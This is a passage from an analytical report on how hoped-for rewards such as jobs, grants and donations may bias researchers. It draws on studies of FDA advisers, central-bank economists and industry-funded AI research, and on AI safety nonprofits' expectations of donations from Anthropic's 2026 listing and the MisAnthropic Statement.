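The plaintiffs and defendants in the 1995 experiment earned a dollar for a good guess, and the forensic experts earned $400, both far less than a lab job could be worth to a researcher. A larger reward might distort judgement more, but not necessarily. When Malmendier and Schmidt tripled the gift, students favoured the giver 50 per cent of the time, down from 68 per cent. Malmendier and Schmidt think people expect a larger gift more and so feel less obliged to reciprocate.

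The experiments were also short. The debaters had 15 minutes to persuade themselves, and nobody followed them for longer than a weekend, while a researcher may hope for a lab job for years. That gives her more time both to absorb a lab's view of itself and to hear her colleagues' objections. Murrie and colleagues expected stronger loyalty in real cases, where experts may deal with the same lawyers for weeks or months.

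Most participants were students with no professional reputation to lose. Murrie's experts had reputations, but they scored the files without an opposing expert or a judge to question them. A safety researcher who publishes a flattering review under her own name faces readers who know the subject, which may restrain her in a way the experiments did not reproduce.

An experiment on AI safety researchers would need about 22 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the largest Murrie found. To have the same chance of detecting an effect as small as the debaters' shift in factual beliefs, it would need roughly 250 in each group. Those 500 people would be at least an eighth of the field by Kidd's estimate.

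## Academic research and the hope of company money

A university researcher can hope for a company's money without wanting to leave the university. Companies pay academics for advice and give them grants, computing power and data, sometimes years after the academics did something that suited the company. Records of this support don't show what academics had hoped to receive.

### Payments that came after the vote

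The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve new drugs. It screens these advisers for existing financial ties, but not for payments they might receive later. The journal Science (2018) looked up what drug companies later paid to 107 physicians who had voted on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. Over nearly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in personal payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Twenty-six of the 40 received more than $100,000, including seven who received more than $1 million.

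The medical ethicist Carl Elliott called this "postponing your reward". An adviser helps a company, feels confident that it will pay him back, and turns out to be right. The payments were common enough that an adviser could reasonably have expected one. But Science did not compare the votes of advisers who later received money with those of advisers who did not, so its investigation can't show that the expectation changed any votes.

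Many of the best-paid advisers already had company money when they voted. Of the 17 who later received over $300,000, 11 had acknowledged support from competitors of a drug they reviewed, and five of those had also acknowledged support from its maker. Their votes could reflect habit or gratitude for past support as easily as hope of future payments.

The payments from competitors are also hard to interpret. After two panels backed wider use of the antipsychotic Seroquel, the largest sums went to a cardiologist who had voted for conditional approval. He or his university received about $63,000 from Seroquel's maker, AstraZeneca, and $1.3 million from its competitors. A competitor might have preferred the panel to reject the drug, so hope of its money gave him no clear reason to vote yes. He denied that such hopes had influenced him. Drug companies and the FDA also look for the same leading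 specialists, so many advisers would have received company money later even if they hadn't considered it when voting.

Research on the votes themselves is mixed. The economist Genevieve Kanter told Science that advisers were more likely to vote for a drug if their only financial ties were to its maker. But *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* found "little significant evidence" that advisers voted in their financial interests. Their level of expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted their votes better. Both results concern financial ties, which are a poor measure of what an adviser hoped to get later. A better test would compare members of the same panel, such as the one that voted seven to one for the blood-clot drug Brilinta in 2010. If companies reward approval, advisers who vote no should later receive less than equally eminent colleagues who vote yes.

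### Economists who judge their employer's policy

Central-bank economists sometimes study whether their own employer's policies work. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge quantities of bonds to revive their economies, a policy called quantitative easing. Economists at the banks and at universities tried to measure its effects. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared the two groups' findings across 54 studies by 116 authors. It recorded each study's main estimate of how far the policy had raised output and prices in the United States, Britain or the euro area. Elisabeth Kempf, who also studied the Moody's analysts, was part of the team.

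All the central-bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers. On average, the studies estimated that the policy had raised output by 1.57 per cent at its peak. Estimates in papers written entirely by central bankers were 0.72 percentage points higher than those in papers written entirely by academics, after adjusting for the country and for the number and experience of the authors. Central bankers also described their results in more positive language.

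Fabo and colleagues then checked whether authors with more favourable findings had better careers. They had 33 usable cases, each pairing a central-bank author with a paper. After the paper came out, 19 of these authors were promoted, 4 were demoted and 10 kept the same rank. Authors whose estimates were one standard deviation larger did better by about 0.6 of a rank, where one full rank is the step from Economist to Senior Economist. The result loses statistical significance when the sample includes authors with no recorded job change, although some of them may not have updated their online profiles. The correlation might also arise because employees who care deeply about the bank both favour its policy and work harder.

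Leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly criticised the bond purchases, so economists there who want to please their managers should find smaller effects. Bundesbank papers' estimates of the peak effect on output were 0.88 points below the academic average, while estimates from other euro-area central banks were 0.44 points above it. However, only two Bundesbank papers estimated this effect, and German economists may have shared their leaders' doubts before they joined the bank.

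Another test did not support the career explanation. Central bankers did not report larger effects for their own bank's programme than for other central banks' programmes. However, few papers covered more than one programme, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

The gap is also disputed. Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek (2022) repeated part of the analysis with methods that give less weight to extreme estimates. The difference in language remained, but the difference in numbers was no longer statistically significant. Weale had a stake in the question because he had sat on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee and written one of the papers that found large effects. Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues replied in *Fifty shades of QE robust evidence* that the extreme estimates came from respected papers that central bankers had cited in speeches, so there was no reason to discount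 them. In their new analysis, central bankers' estimates were higher throughout the range, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. The gap in the peak effect on output was 0.77 points near the bottom of the range and 1.87 near the top. A few very favourable papers therefore affect the average more than a small upward shift across all papers.

Favourable papers could also dominate because of which papers the banks release. Fabo and colleagues surveyed heads of research, and 24 central banks replied. Managers at nine of them reviewed every paper before publication, and at two-thirds of the banks the head of research always had to approve it. If managers hold back some unwelcome papers, the published ones will look favourable even if no economist changed a result. Most of the banks gave poor methods or weak results as grounds for rejection, which are legitimate reasons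 but leave room for judgement.

### Funding people who already agree

Companies can have the same effect on outside research by choosing whom to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called industrial selection. Scientists have different views and methods, and a company funds those whose work already suits it but doesn't interfere with their work. The funded scientists publish more, get better jobs and become editors and reviewers, so their approach spreads.

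In a hypothetical field, 100 researchers each publish one paper a year about a product, and half find that it does harm. The product's maker gives grants to 20 of the researchers who find no harm, and each of them then publishes three papers a year. The field now produces 50 papers a year that find harm and 90 that do not. The share that find harm has fallen from 50 per cent to 36 per cent, although every researcher believes what she did before and reports it honestly.

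Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Many of these scientists rose to prominence. Companies can also fund sound research on causes of a problem other than their own products, as Coca-Cola has done by paying for studies of how inactivity contributes to obesity. The article is an argument supported by cases, mostly about social media, and it does not measure how much selective funding has altered any field.

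Selective funding can also influence researchers who haven't received it, by leading them to expect rewards for similar work. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, later experts infer what a firm wants from its visible hires, and researchers could infer the same from visible grants. Even if the company chose the first 20 researchers for views they already held, a student who sees who received the money has a reason to choose a similar topic or method.

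Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, suspect that something like this happens in AI safety. They argue that calls for technical proposals discourage researchers from even writing proposals for studies of how AI affects people, and they give as examples an OpenAI grant programme and the Alignment Project, whose backers include several AI companies. A researcher may change her plans to suit the available funding without being afraid to criticise anyone, but the result can still be fewer studies of the harm that a company's products do.

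The argument accompanies a survey of 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviews with 17 of them. Most worked in universities, and many came from a single conference's attendance list. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3, and effects on their careers at 0.93 as barriers to research with human participants. The low career score is little evidence of whether career concerns discourage criticism of AI labs, because the survey asked about one type of research, not about withheld opinions.

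Several experts were willing to say in confidential interviews that they doubted company research was neutral. A policy manager at a nonprofit said that the labs have business reasons to make their models look extremely robust, and worried that people trust them because they employ the best scientists. A doctoral student described being cautious for a reason unrelated to company money. The student's adviser, who had power over the student's career, cared only about technical performance, so the student planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research and "shoehorn in" the topics that mattered.

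### Company ties in AI papers

One of the two main ways researchers have counted companies' links to AI papers is by looking at authors' employers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) did this in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, which covers natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots. They downloaded papers from the field's main archive and used software to label each author's affiliation. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65 per cent had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 per cent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. The share was 35 per cent at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, but 18 per cent at workshops.

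Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they did not test whether company-affiliated authors reached different conclusions. Their method would also miss the people most relevant to anticipatory capture, because a doctoral student who hopes to join a lab lists only her university. They suggest comparing the same authors' work before and after they gain a company affiliation. To detect the influence of an expected reward, researchers would have to look especially closely at the last papers before the move.

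In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, concentrating on 2018 to 2022. They identified funders from the acknowledgments in each paper.

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 |

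Only about a tenth of the papers named company funding, a much smaller share than Bosten and Kleinberg found with company affiliations. Authors sometimes forget to name funders, and a company employee may have no separate grant to report. Company-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but papers with public funding and papers with no funding favoured their own groups even more, so the title's claim of "greater insularity" should be read with care.

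The citation gap shows that company-funded papers get more attention, but it doesn't explain why. Companies may choose stronger researchers or pay for better experiments. They also release widely cited tools, such as Meta's PyTorch, which researchers use to build AI models. Nor do citation counts measure candour. A paper that cites a lab adds one to the lab's total whether it exposes a dangerous flaw in the lab's model or uses the model to sort emails. The counts might look the same even if every company-funded author had deleted a critical paragraph before publication. Studying candour would require reading what the papers conclude about the companies and, ideally, comparing drafts.

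The best-known complaint about these ties is Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compared large technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on health research. It reported that a large majority of computer science academics had worked for these companies or received funding or awards from them. One objection is that the products differ. Cigarettes had little benefit to offset their harm, and tobacco companies concealed what they knew about that harm, while AI has real uses and computer scientists have good reasons to work with the companies that build it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who also criticize company influence, accept that collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get. The comparison holds up better for the companies' methods, since a company can choose which research to fund regardless of what it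 sells. But the paper's count of academics with company ties includes any past award, so it can't show that the money influenced anyone.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticize a 2024 article in which 17 researchers asked governments to demand strong evidence before committing to far-reaching AI rules. They say that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. The five included a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. A later note said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

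Readers had good reason to want this information, because new rules could have affected these companies. The ties do not show that the five wrote anything they did not believe. Casper and colleagues report no such ties for the other 12 authors, who signed the same article. The five also already held their company positions, so their ties are evidence about rewards already received. A researcher who hopes to found or join a company has nothing to list, so even a complete disclosure would not have shown that hope.

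### Access to data and models

Some research is impossible without a company's cooperation. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that universities find it increasingly hard to question or reproduce the workings of leading AI models, because private labs hold the data, computing power and models. A researcher who needs these can come to depend on a lab even if it has never paid her.

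The inequality used earlier for jobs also applies to data access. Suppose a researcher expects to publish four papers if a company renews her access to its data, and one if it does not. She thinks a critical article would lower her chance of renewal from 80 per cent to 60. The article would then reduce her expected output by 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 of a paper. If she could publish three papers using another source of data, the reduction would be only 0.2. Researchers can often replace a grant with money from another funder, but usually only one company holds the records of how people use its product. Access can therefore give a company more influence than a grant that costs it the same amount.

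Researchers may hope to gain access or fear losing it, and social media research has examples of both. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the two lead academics who worked with Meta on a large study of the 2020 US election already had ties to the company. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve the experiments. The study's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Anyone who hoped to join the next project could see that it helped to be on good terms with Meta.

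Other researchers lost their access to platform data. X, formerly Twitter, told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think fear of such losses may also discourage researchers from publishing work based on data they collected without a platform's permission. They don't measure how often this happens.

Access can influence results for reasons that have little to do with researchers' courage. In the election study, people who stopped using the platform voted for Donald Trump less often, by 2.6 per cent. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 1.5 per cent, but it rose to 7.6 per cent after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, so the study did not count the result as significant. The correction is good practice, but Meta had accepted probabilities of up to 10 per cent in earlier research on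 the benefits of its platform, and the voting result would have met that standard. Someone who reads only the conclusions would not notice that the test for harm was stricter than the test for benefit.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) write in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that academic partnerships with AI companies typically give researchers very limited access and require the company's approval to publish. A university researcher under such an agreement is in much the same position as a central-bank economist whose manager reviews her paper.

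Strauss and colleagues also classified 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Only 4 per cent of the company papers and 6 per cent of the university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in everyday use, such as misinformation, persuasion or medical advice. Academics may avoid these topics to stay on good terms with the labs, but they may also lack the necessary data or prefer other questions. They have not simply followed the companies, since they continued research on ethics and bias as companies lost interest in it.

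Most AI safety researchers have more freedom than those who study social media. They can test a released model as paying customers, and some developers publish models that anyone can download and keep, even if the developer dislikes the findings. The pressure is greatest on people who need records of how the public uses a model or, like many outside evaluators, early access to an unreleased one.

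### Selection or changed behaviour

None of these studies can show exactly how much of the pattern each cause explains. The central-bank research comes closest because it compares conclusions on the same question, but economists who believe in government action may be more likely to join central banks. To separate this selection from changed behaviour, researchers would have to follow economists who moved from universities to central banks. If their estimates of the peak effect on output rose by 0.2 points when they moved, changed behaviour would explain a little over a quarter of the 0.72-point gap. The rest would come from differences in who joined the banks and which papers the banks released.

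Selection probably explains more of the pattern in academic research than researchers changing their conclusions to please companies. A company can have a large effect just by preferring some researchers to others, as every funder does, and it needs no one's cooperation to do so. The payments to drug advisers, the citation gap and the frequent company ties would all look much the same if no academic had changed anything to please a company. The evidence that researchers changed their conclusions consists mainly of 33 career outcomes and two Bundesbank papers on output. This judgement could be wrong, because selection leaves records of grants and jobs, while a softened conclusion usually leaves no trace.

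The influence of hoped-for company money is hardest to identify in a researcher's choice of topic, because someone who picks a subject in the hope of a grant may write the same papers as someone who picks it out of interest. Researchers can change their topic more easily than their conclusions, and without lying, so the hope of company money probably affects what they study more than what they report.

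## Donations expected from Anthropic and OpenAI wealth

Most studies of company money in universities start from payments that academics have already received, then guess what the academics had hoped for. At the end of 2026, by contrast, AI safety nonprofits are expecting donations that mostly haven't been made. An enormous sum exists, and some of its owners have promised to give away most of their share, but for now they can donate only a little of it.

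Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at the listing price, as Pollard reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined equity of the company's 5,300 employees at $232 billion. Non-founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, at most about $23 billion in total.

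These expected donations make it unusually easy to separate the influence of a future reward from that of past gifts. If a nonprofit with no Anthropic money softens its criticism this winter, it can't be acting out of gratitude or fear of losing gifts it already receives. The separation is imperfect because Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, according to Transformer, so some of them have had money to give for months.

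Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.85 billion a year, as much as Manifund expects it to receive in total in 2026.

The value of these donations depends on the share price. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and has since slipped closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion. A nonprofit that hopes for a gift therefore has a small stake in the company's success, much as an employee does. One critical blog post won't move the share price, but a group that succeeded in halting frontier AI development would reduce the funding it might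 receive.

Nonprofits have learnt to be wary of such promises. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, groups that had counted on grants from its charitable Future Fund lost them. Many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists now know not to rely too heavily on one funder.

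Some organisations have still acted on the expectation. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, secured investment this year to supply many more phones because it expects a boom in donations. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the global health grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion in July, explaining that it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". The effect of expected donations on what nonprofits say is harder to establish than their effect on decisions like these.

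### How the gifts would arrive

Some of the money would come from Anthropic itself, which matches employees' donations of shares with shares of its own. A nonprofit that accepts a donation from an employee may therefore also receive one from the company.

Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, which would be worth $75 billion at the listing price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund's influence on public criticism will depend on who picks the grantees. If executives help choose them, applicants will have to worry about what the company thinks of them, whereas a personal gift depends only on the donor's opinion.

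Coefficient Giving is also linked to Anthropic, because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor. A spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That nonprofit now gains when the shares rise in value. Since its name isn't public, Coefficient's grantees can't tell whether any of their future funding depends on that nonprofit.

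### What people predicted

People in the field worried about this money long before the listing. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, an undated thread on a forum for effective altruists, opened with the guess that donors from the company would "probably be pro-Anthropic". It then asked how the community could stop those donors' shared opinions from distorting its judgement.

One reply described a route to the same result that involves no pressure on anyone. The commenter wanted a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and expected Anthropic's staff to disagree. People who want a ban mostly don't take jobs at AI companies, and colleagues change the minds of some who do. Donors like these would sincerely prefer to fund other things. This is a selection effect among the donors, and it would leave critics short of money even if every donor were scrupulously fair.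 (The same commenter thought Anthropic unlikely to go public at a time that mattered, so forecasts from this thread deserve some caution.)

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. The new version recommends that leading developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reported that Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, then pointed out that many employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become "a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

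A rule about financial interests would cover a reviewer who owned Anthropic shares, but probably not one who hoped someone would donate some, because she would have nothing to declare. Karnofsky had no motive to invent this problem, so his remark is stronger evidence that it exists than the same remark from a critic would be.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suited their interests, and warned that nonprofits that took the money could lose credibility with the public. Transformer wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that little would reach Evitable, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. It expected more to go to groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible.

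By March, Anthropic's staff had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who want to regulate AI, among them Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom supporters regard as champions of AI safety. But Anthropic itself had given $20 million to a group that backs such candidates, so these donations are weak evidence that staff will fund things their employer dislikes.

These people predicted whom donors would choose, and none predicted that nonprofits would change what they say. Still, a nonprofit director who read the forecasts in March had a fair idea of what would please the donors, months before any donor had turned anyone down. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, experts learn what a firm wants from whom it has hired, whereas the nonprofits could learn what donors want from public speculation, which may be wrong.

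### The MisAnthropic Statement

The day before the listing, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that would benefit it. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

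The organiser was the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises CAIS's more detailed charges, which are that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) at first described its role modestly, announcing in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in *AISN #86* (2026) that CAIS had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories.

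The first list had about 90 names. Most were professors, writers and technology executives from outside AI safety, but perhaps a quarter work on AI safety or campaign about it. They included MIRI president Nate Soares, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had complained about undisclosed company ties in AI policy, also signed.

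The most interesting signatory is Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, whose only initial funding was a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If researchers believed that attacking Anthropic would offend Coefficient, Irving had more reason than almost anyone not to sign. His signature suggests that he either didn't believe this or didn't care. But this is only one case, and a well-known scientist with a large grant may feel safer than a small group still applying for its first.

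Other signatories had less to lose. They included the heads of PauseAI US, Evitable and MIRI, the organisations Transformer had identified in March as unlikely to benefit from Anthropic's wealth. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had already accused Coefficient of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Their signing fits the simple inequality, since people with no chance of a reward lose nothing by speaking. But these groups' opposition to building superintelligence also explains why donors from Anthropic were unlikely to fund them and why their heads were likely to sign.

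People criticised Anthropic publicly despite the prospect that its probable donors would make the largest donations in the field's history. Nolan reports that prominent safety figures broke openly with the company as the listing approached, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was named in the article but the researchers he described were not, which could mean that they were afraid to be named or that nobody asked them.

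### Why some groups did not sign

In a social media post, Hendrycks wrote that some groups agreed with the statement in private but were missing from it because they feared for their relationships or future funding.

That would be a clear case of anticipatory capture. Hendrycks described no threat from Anthropic or its staff, but anticipatory capture doesn't require one. He also named no groups, which is a bigger problem because nobody else can ask them what they meant. None of them seems to have come forward to confirm or dispute his account.

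Even if Hendrycks reported the conversations accurately, the directors may not have told him their real reasons. A director who thinks the statement is unfair but wants to stay on good terms with him may find it easier to cite financial worries than to argue, and her excuse would then overstate the role of money. Public explanations could understate it, because a director who really was worried about money might tell everyone else that she disliked the wording.

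"Relationships" also covers much more than donations. According to Transformer, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. A nonprofit director might stay quiet to keep a friend, or early access to a model, without ever thinking about the share sale.

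Nonprofits are also unusually easy to deter from signing public statements. Suppose a nonprofit thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of a $5 million gift from Anthropic staff, and that signing would cut this to 18 per cent. The expected cost of signing is $100,000. One more name adds little to a list that already includes Nobel laureates, so the nonprofit would probably decline even if it fully agreed with the statement. It might still publish a damning analysis of Anthropic's next safety report, because its expertise would add something that no one else could. A refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that a group is silent in general.

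People had many ordinary reasons to refuse to sign. A signatory had to endorse several claims at once, including one about motive. Someone could strongly object to the weaker safety policy and still doubt that the company wants to "amass power". Mowshowitz (2026), for example, is a frequent critic with mixed views. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he calls Anthropic frustrating and its safety culture inadequate, but credits it with bold stands that required large sacrifices.

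Some cautious safety researchers may have stayed away because of who else was signing. The list includes Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and several advocates of open-source AI. Hendrycks presented this breadth as a strength and said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

Many people in AI safety also disagree with the statement. Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* divides the field into those who want to race to superintelligence safely, because they think somebody will build it anyway, and those who don't want a race at all. People in the first camp have little reason to condemn a company for following their own strategy. In *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, awestover describes moving in Anthropic's direction and gives reasons that don't concern money. The post credits the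 company with having a safety team, a better safety culture than OpenAI's and a record of sacrifices that show it cares.

Nobody on the first list gave METR, FAR.AI or Epoch AI as an affiliation. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, so hope of a gift from Anthropic's founders can't explain its absence. As an outside evaluator, METR may want to look impartial, or may need cooperation from the companies it evaluates.

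Declining to sign a statement one agrees with is apparently normal in this field. For example, *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* answers objections from alignment researchers, mostly outside the frontier labs, some of whom agreed with a call for a ban but would not sign it. This doesn't rule out money as a reason for not signing, however, because a ban would be at least as unwelcome to the labs as the attack on Anthropic.

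### The organisers' interests and Anthropic's replies

Hendrycks's explanation was convenient for him because it made the absence of well-known safety groups a sign that Anthropic had cowed them, rather than a sign that they rejected his statement. He also has a past connection to a competitor, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which named him as an adviser when it launched in 2023, though for a token salary. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who now runs another AI company, signed the statement. Thomas Wolf, who also signed, co-founded Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that could suffer from the sort of regulation Anthropic supports.

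The charges may still be true. CAIS had no published policy against donations from lab employees as of March, so it could have hoped for some of the new money, and it must now expect less because it made the charges. But strong criticism may appeal to other funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which lists speed limits on AI among its priorities.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to make AI firms compete on safety and remains true to its vision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had responded to similar criticisms at greater length in October, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode published nine objections to the company. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange.

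Calvin's nine objections included the weaker safety policy, Anthropic's heavy spending on automating AI research, and a draft bill it had given Congress that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei called some of the items ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that the company could have handled three of the nine better, including the bill. He also called himself a fan of Calvin's investigative work and wrote that something would be wrong if companies like his were not "harshly criticized basically every day".

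The chief executive's courteous reply should have reassured any nonprofits that judge their chances of funding by how a lab treats its critics. But it is limited evidence, because being polite to a critic is much easier than giving one a grant, and most of the money belongs to other people, who may take criticism of their life's work more personally. Nonprofits will learn more once the shares can be donated and they see whether any known critics receive gifts.

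### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's listing is further off. The company filed preliminary papers in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had delayed its plans, according to NPR. For now the main source of expected donations is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns roughly a quarter of the company. Researchers can more easily offend a single institution than thousands of separate employees. The foundation has also begun to make grants, so researchers already feel grateful for past money as well as hopeful about future money.

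A better time to look for an effect is 2025, when OpenAI was negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over a plan to restructure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and critics feared that the plan would free its business from the charity's control. That September, while the talks continued, OpenAI invited community nonprofits to apply for grants from a $50 million fund. The attorneys general let a revised plan proceed in late October. Applicants therefore had a reason to keep quiet while objections might still have affected the decision.

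Many nonprofits did object to OpenAI's restructuring. Dozens of California groups formed a coalition to press the state's attorney general to protect the charity's assets, and former OpenAI employees joined academics and nonprofit leaders in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. Both efforts were under way by the spring, before the fund opened, so they don't show how groups behaved once they had applied for OpenAI's money.

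In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed it, including Encode and the Midas Project, as part of its legal fight with Musk. If a small group went quiet afterwards, the reason might have been fear of legal bills rather than hope of grants. But people at both of these nonprofits continued to speak out. Calvin, who works for Encode, later wrote the criticism that Amodei answered, and Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, signed the statement against Anthropic.

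There is no good public evidence that any nonprofit kept quiet about OpenAI's restructuring because it hoped for a grant. There is little evidence against it either, since nobody seems to have compared the applicants with similar groups that didn't apply. OpenAI has published the names of groups that won grants, but the names of unsuccessful applicants would be more useful to a researcher, because those groups hoped for money and never got any. Even a full list might reveal little about AI safety groups, however, because most of the applicants were local charities with no reason to comment on AI.

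### A test of Hendrycks's claim

For a fair test, researchers would need to sort AI safety organisations by how much they stand to gain from Anthropic's donors, and do so before looking at who signed. They could check whether each organisation accepts gifts from lab staff, whether it works on subjects those donors like, and how badly it needs new funders.

They should then ask the leaders, anonymously, whether they agreed with the statement on the day it came out. Suppose there are 50 organisations with much to hope for and 50 with little, and the results look like this:

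| Organisations | Leaders who privately agreed | Leaders who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Little to hope for (50) | 25 | 20 |
| Much to hope for (50) | 15 | 6 |

In this invented example, 40 per cent of the first group signed and 12 per cent of the second, a gap of 28 points. Part of the gap exists because fewer leaders in the second group agreed. If the 15 who did agree had been as willing to sign as those who agreed in the first group, 12 of them would have signed, or 24 per cent of the second group. Different opinions therefore account for 16 points of the gap. Hendrycks's claim concerns only the other 12 points, which arise because leaders in the second group who agreed were less willing to sign.

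Anyone who counted only signatures would have attributed the whole gap to money. But the survey could miss some of money's influence. A leader who has hoped for Anthropic's money for a year may have come to think better of the company, like the debaters who persuaded themselves in 15 minutes, and she would then count as someone who honestly disagreed. Asking people what they thought before the listing would help only if they remember accurately, so old blog posts and emails would be better evidence.

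The field may also be too small for a survey to detect a difference reliably. Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the one in the invented numbers. But if the true rates of signing among leaders who agreed were 80 and 60 per cent, the survey would need about 80 such leaders in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would probably have to include individual researchers as well as directors.

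Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes a simpler comparison of this type. He cites Grace and colleagues' survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of whom worked at universities and had no company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10 per cent or higher. He concludes that experts without company ties are as worried as those with them, so company money can't be the source of the worry. This argument works for fear of AI, which the labs also express, but not for criticism of a particular lab, where people with ties have a reason to differ from those without.

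Researchers could also follow the same organisations past spring 2027, when employees will be free to give. If a group that privately agreed with the statement receives nothing and then begins to attack Anthropic in public, Hendrycks's account will look more likely. But anger at the rejection could also explain the attacks, so researchers would need to have recorded the group's private opinion beforehand.

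## What job seekers, employees and leavers say about the labs

Researchers have described their own dealings with the labs in essays, resignation posts and forum arguments. If the hope of a lab job makes people hold back criticism, those who might still join a lab should criticize the labs more mildly than those who have given up on working at one. Current employees are a separate case because they could lose a job they already have.

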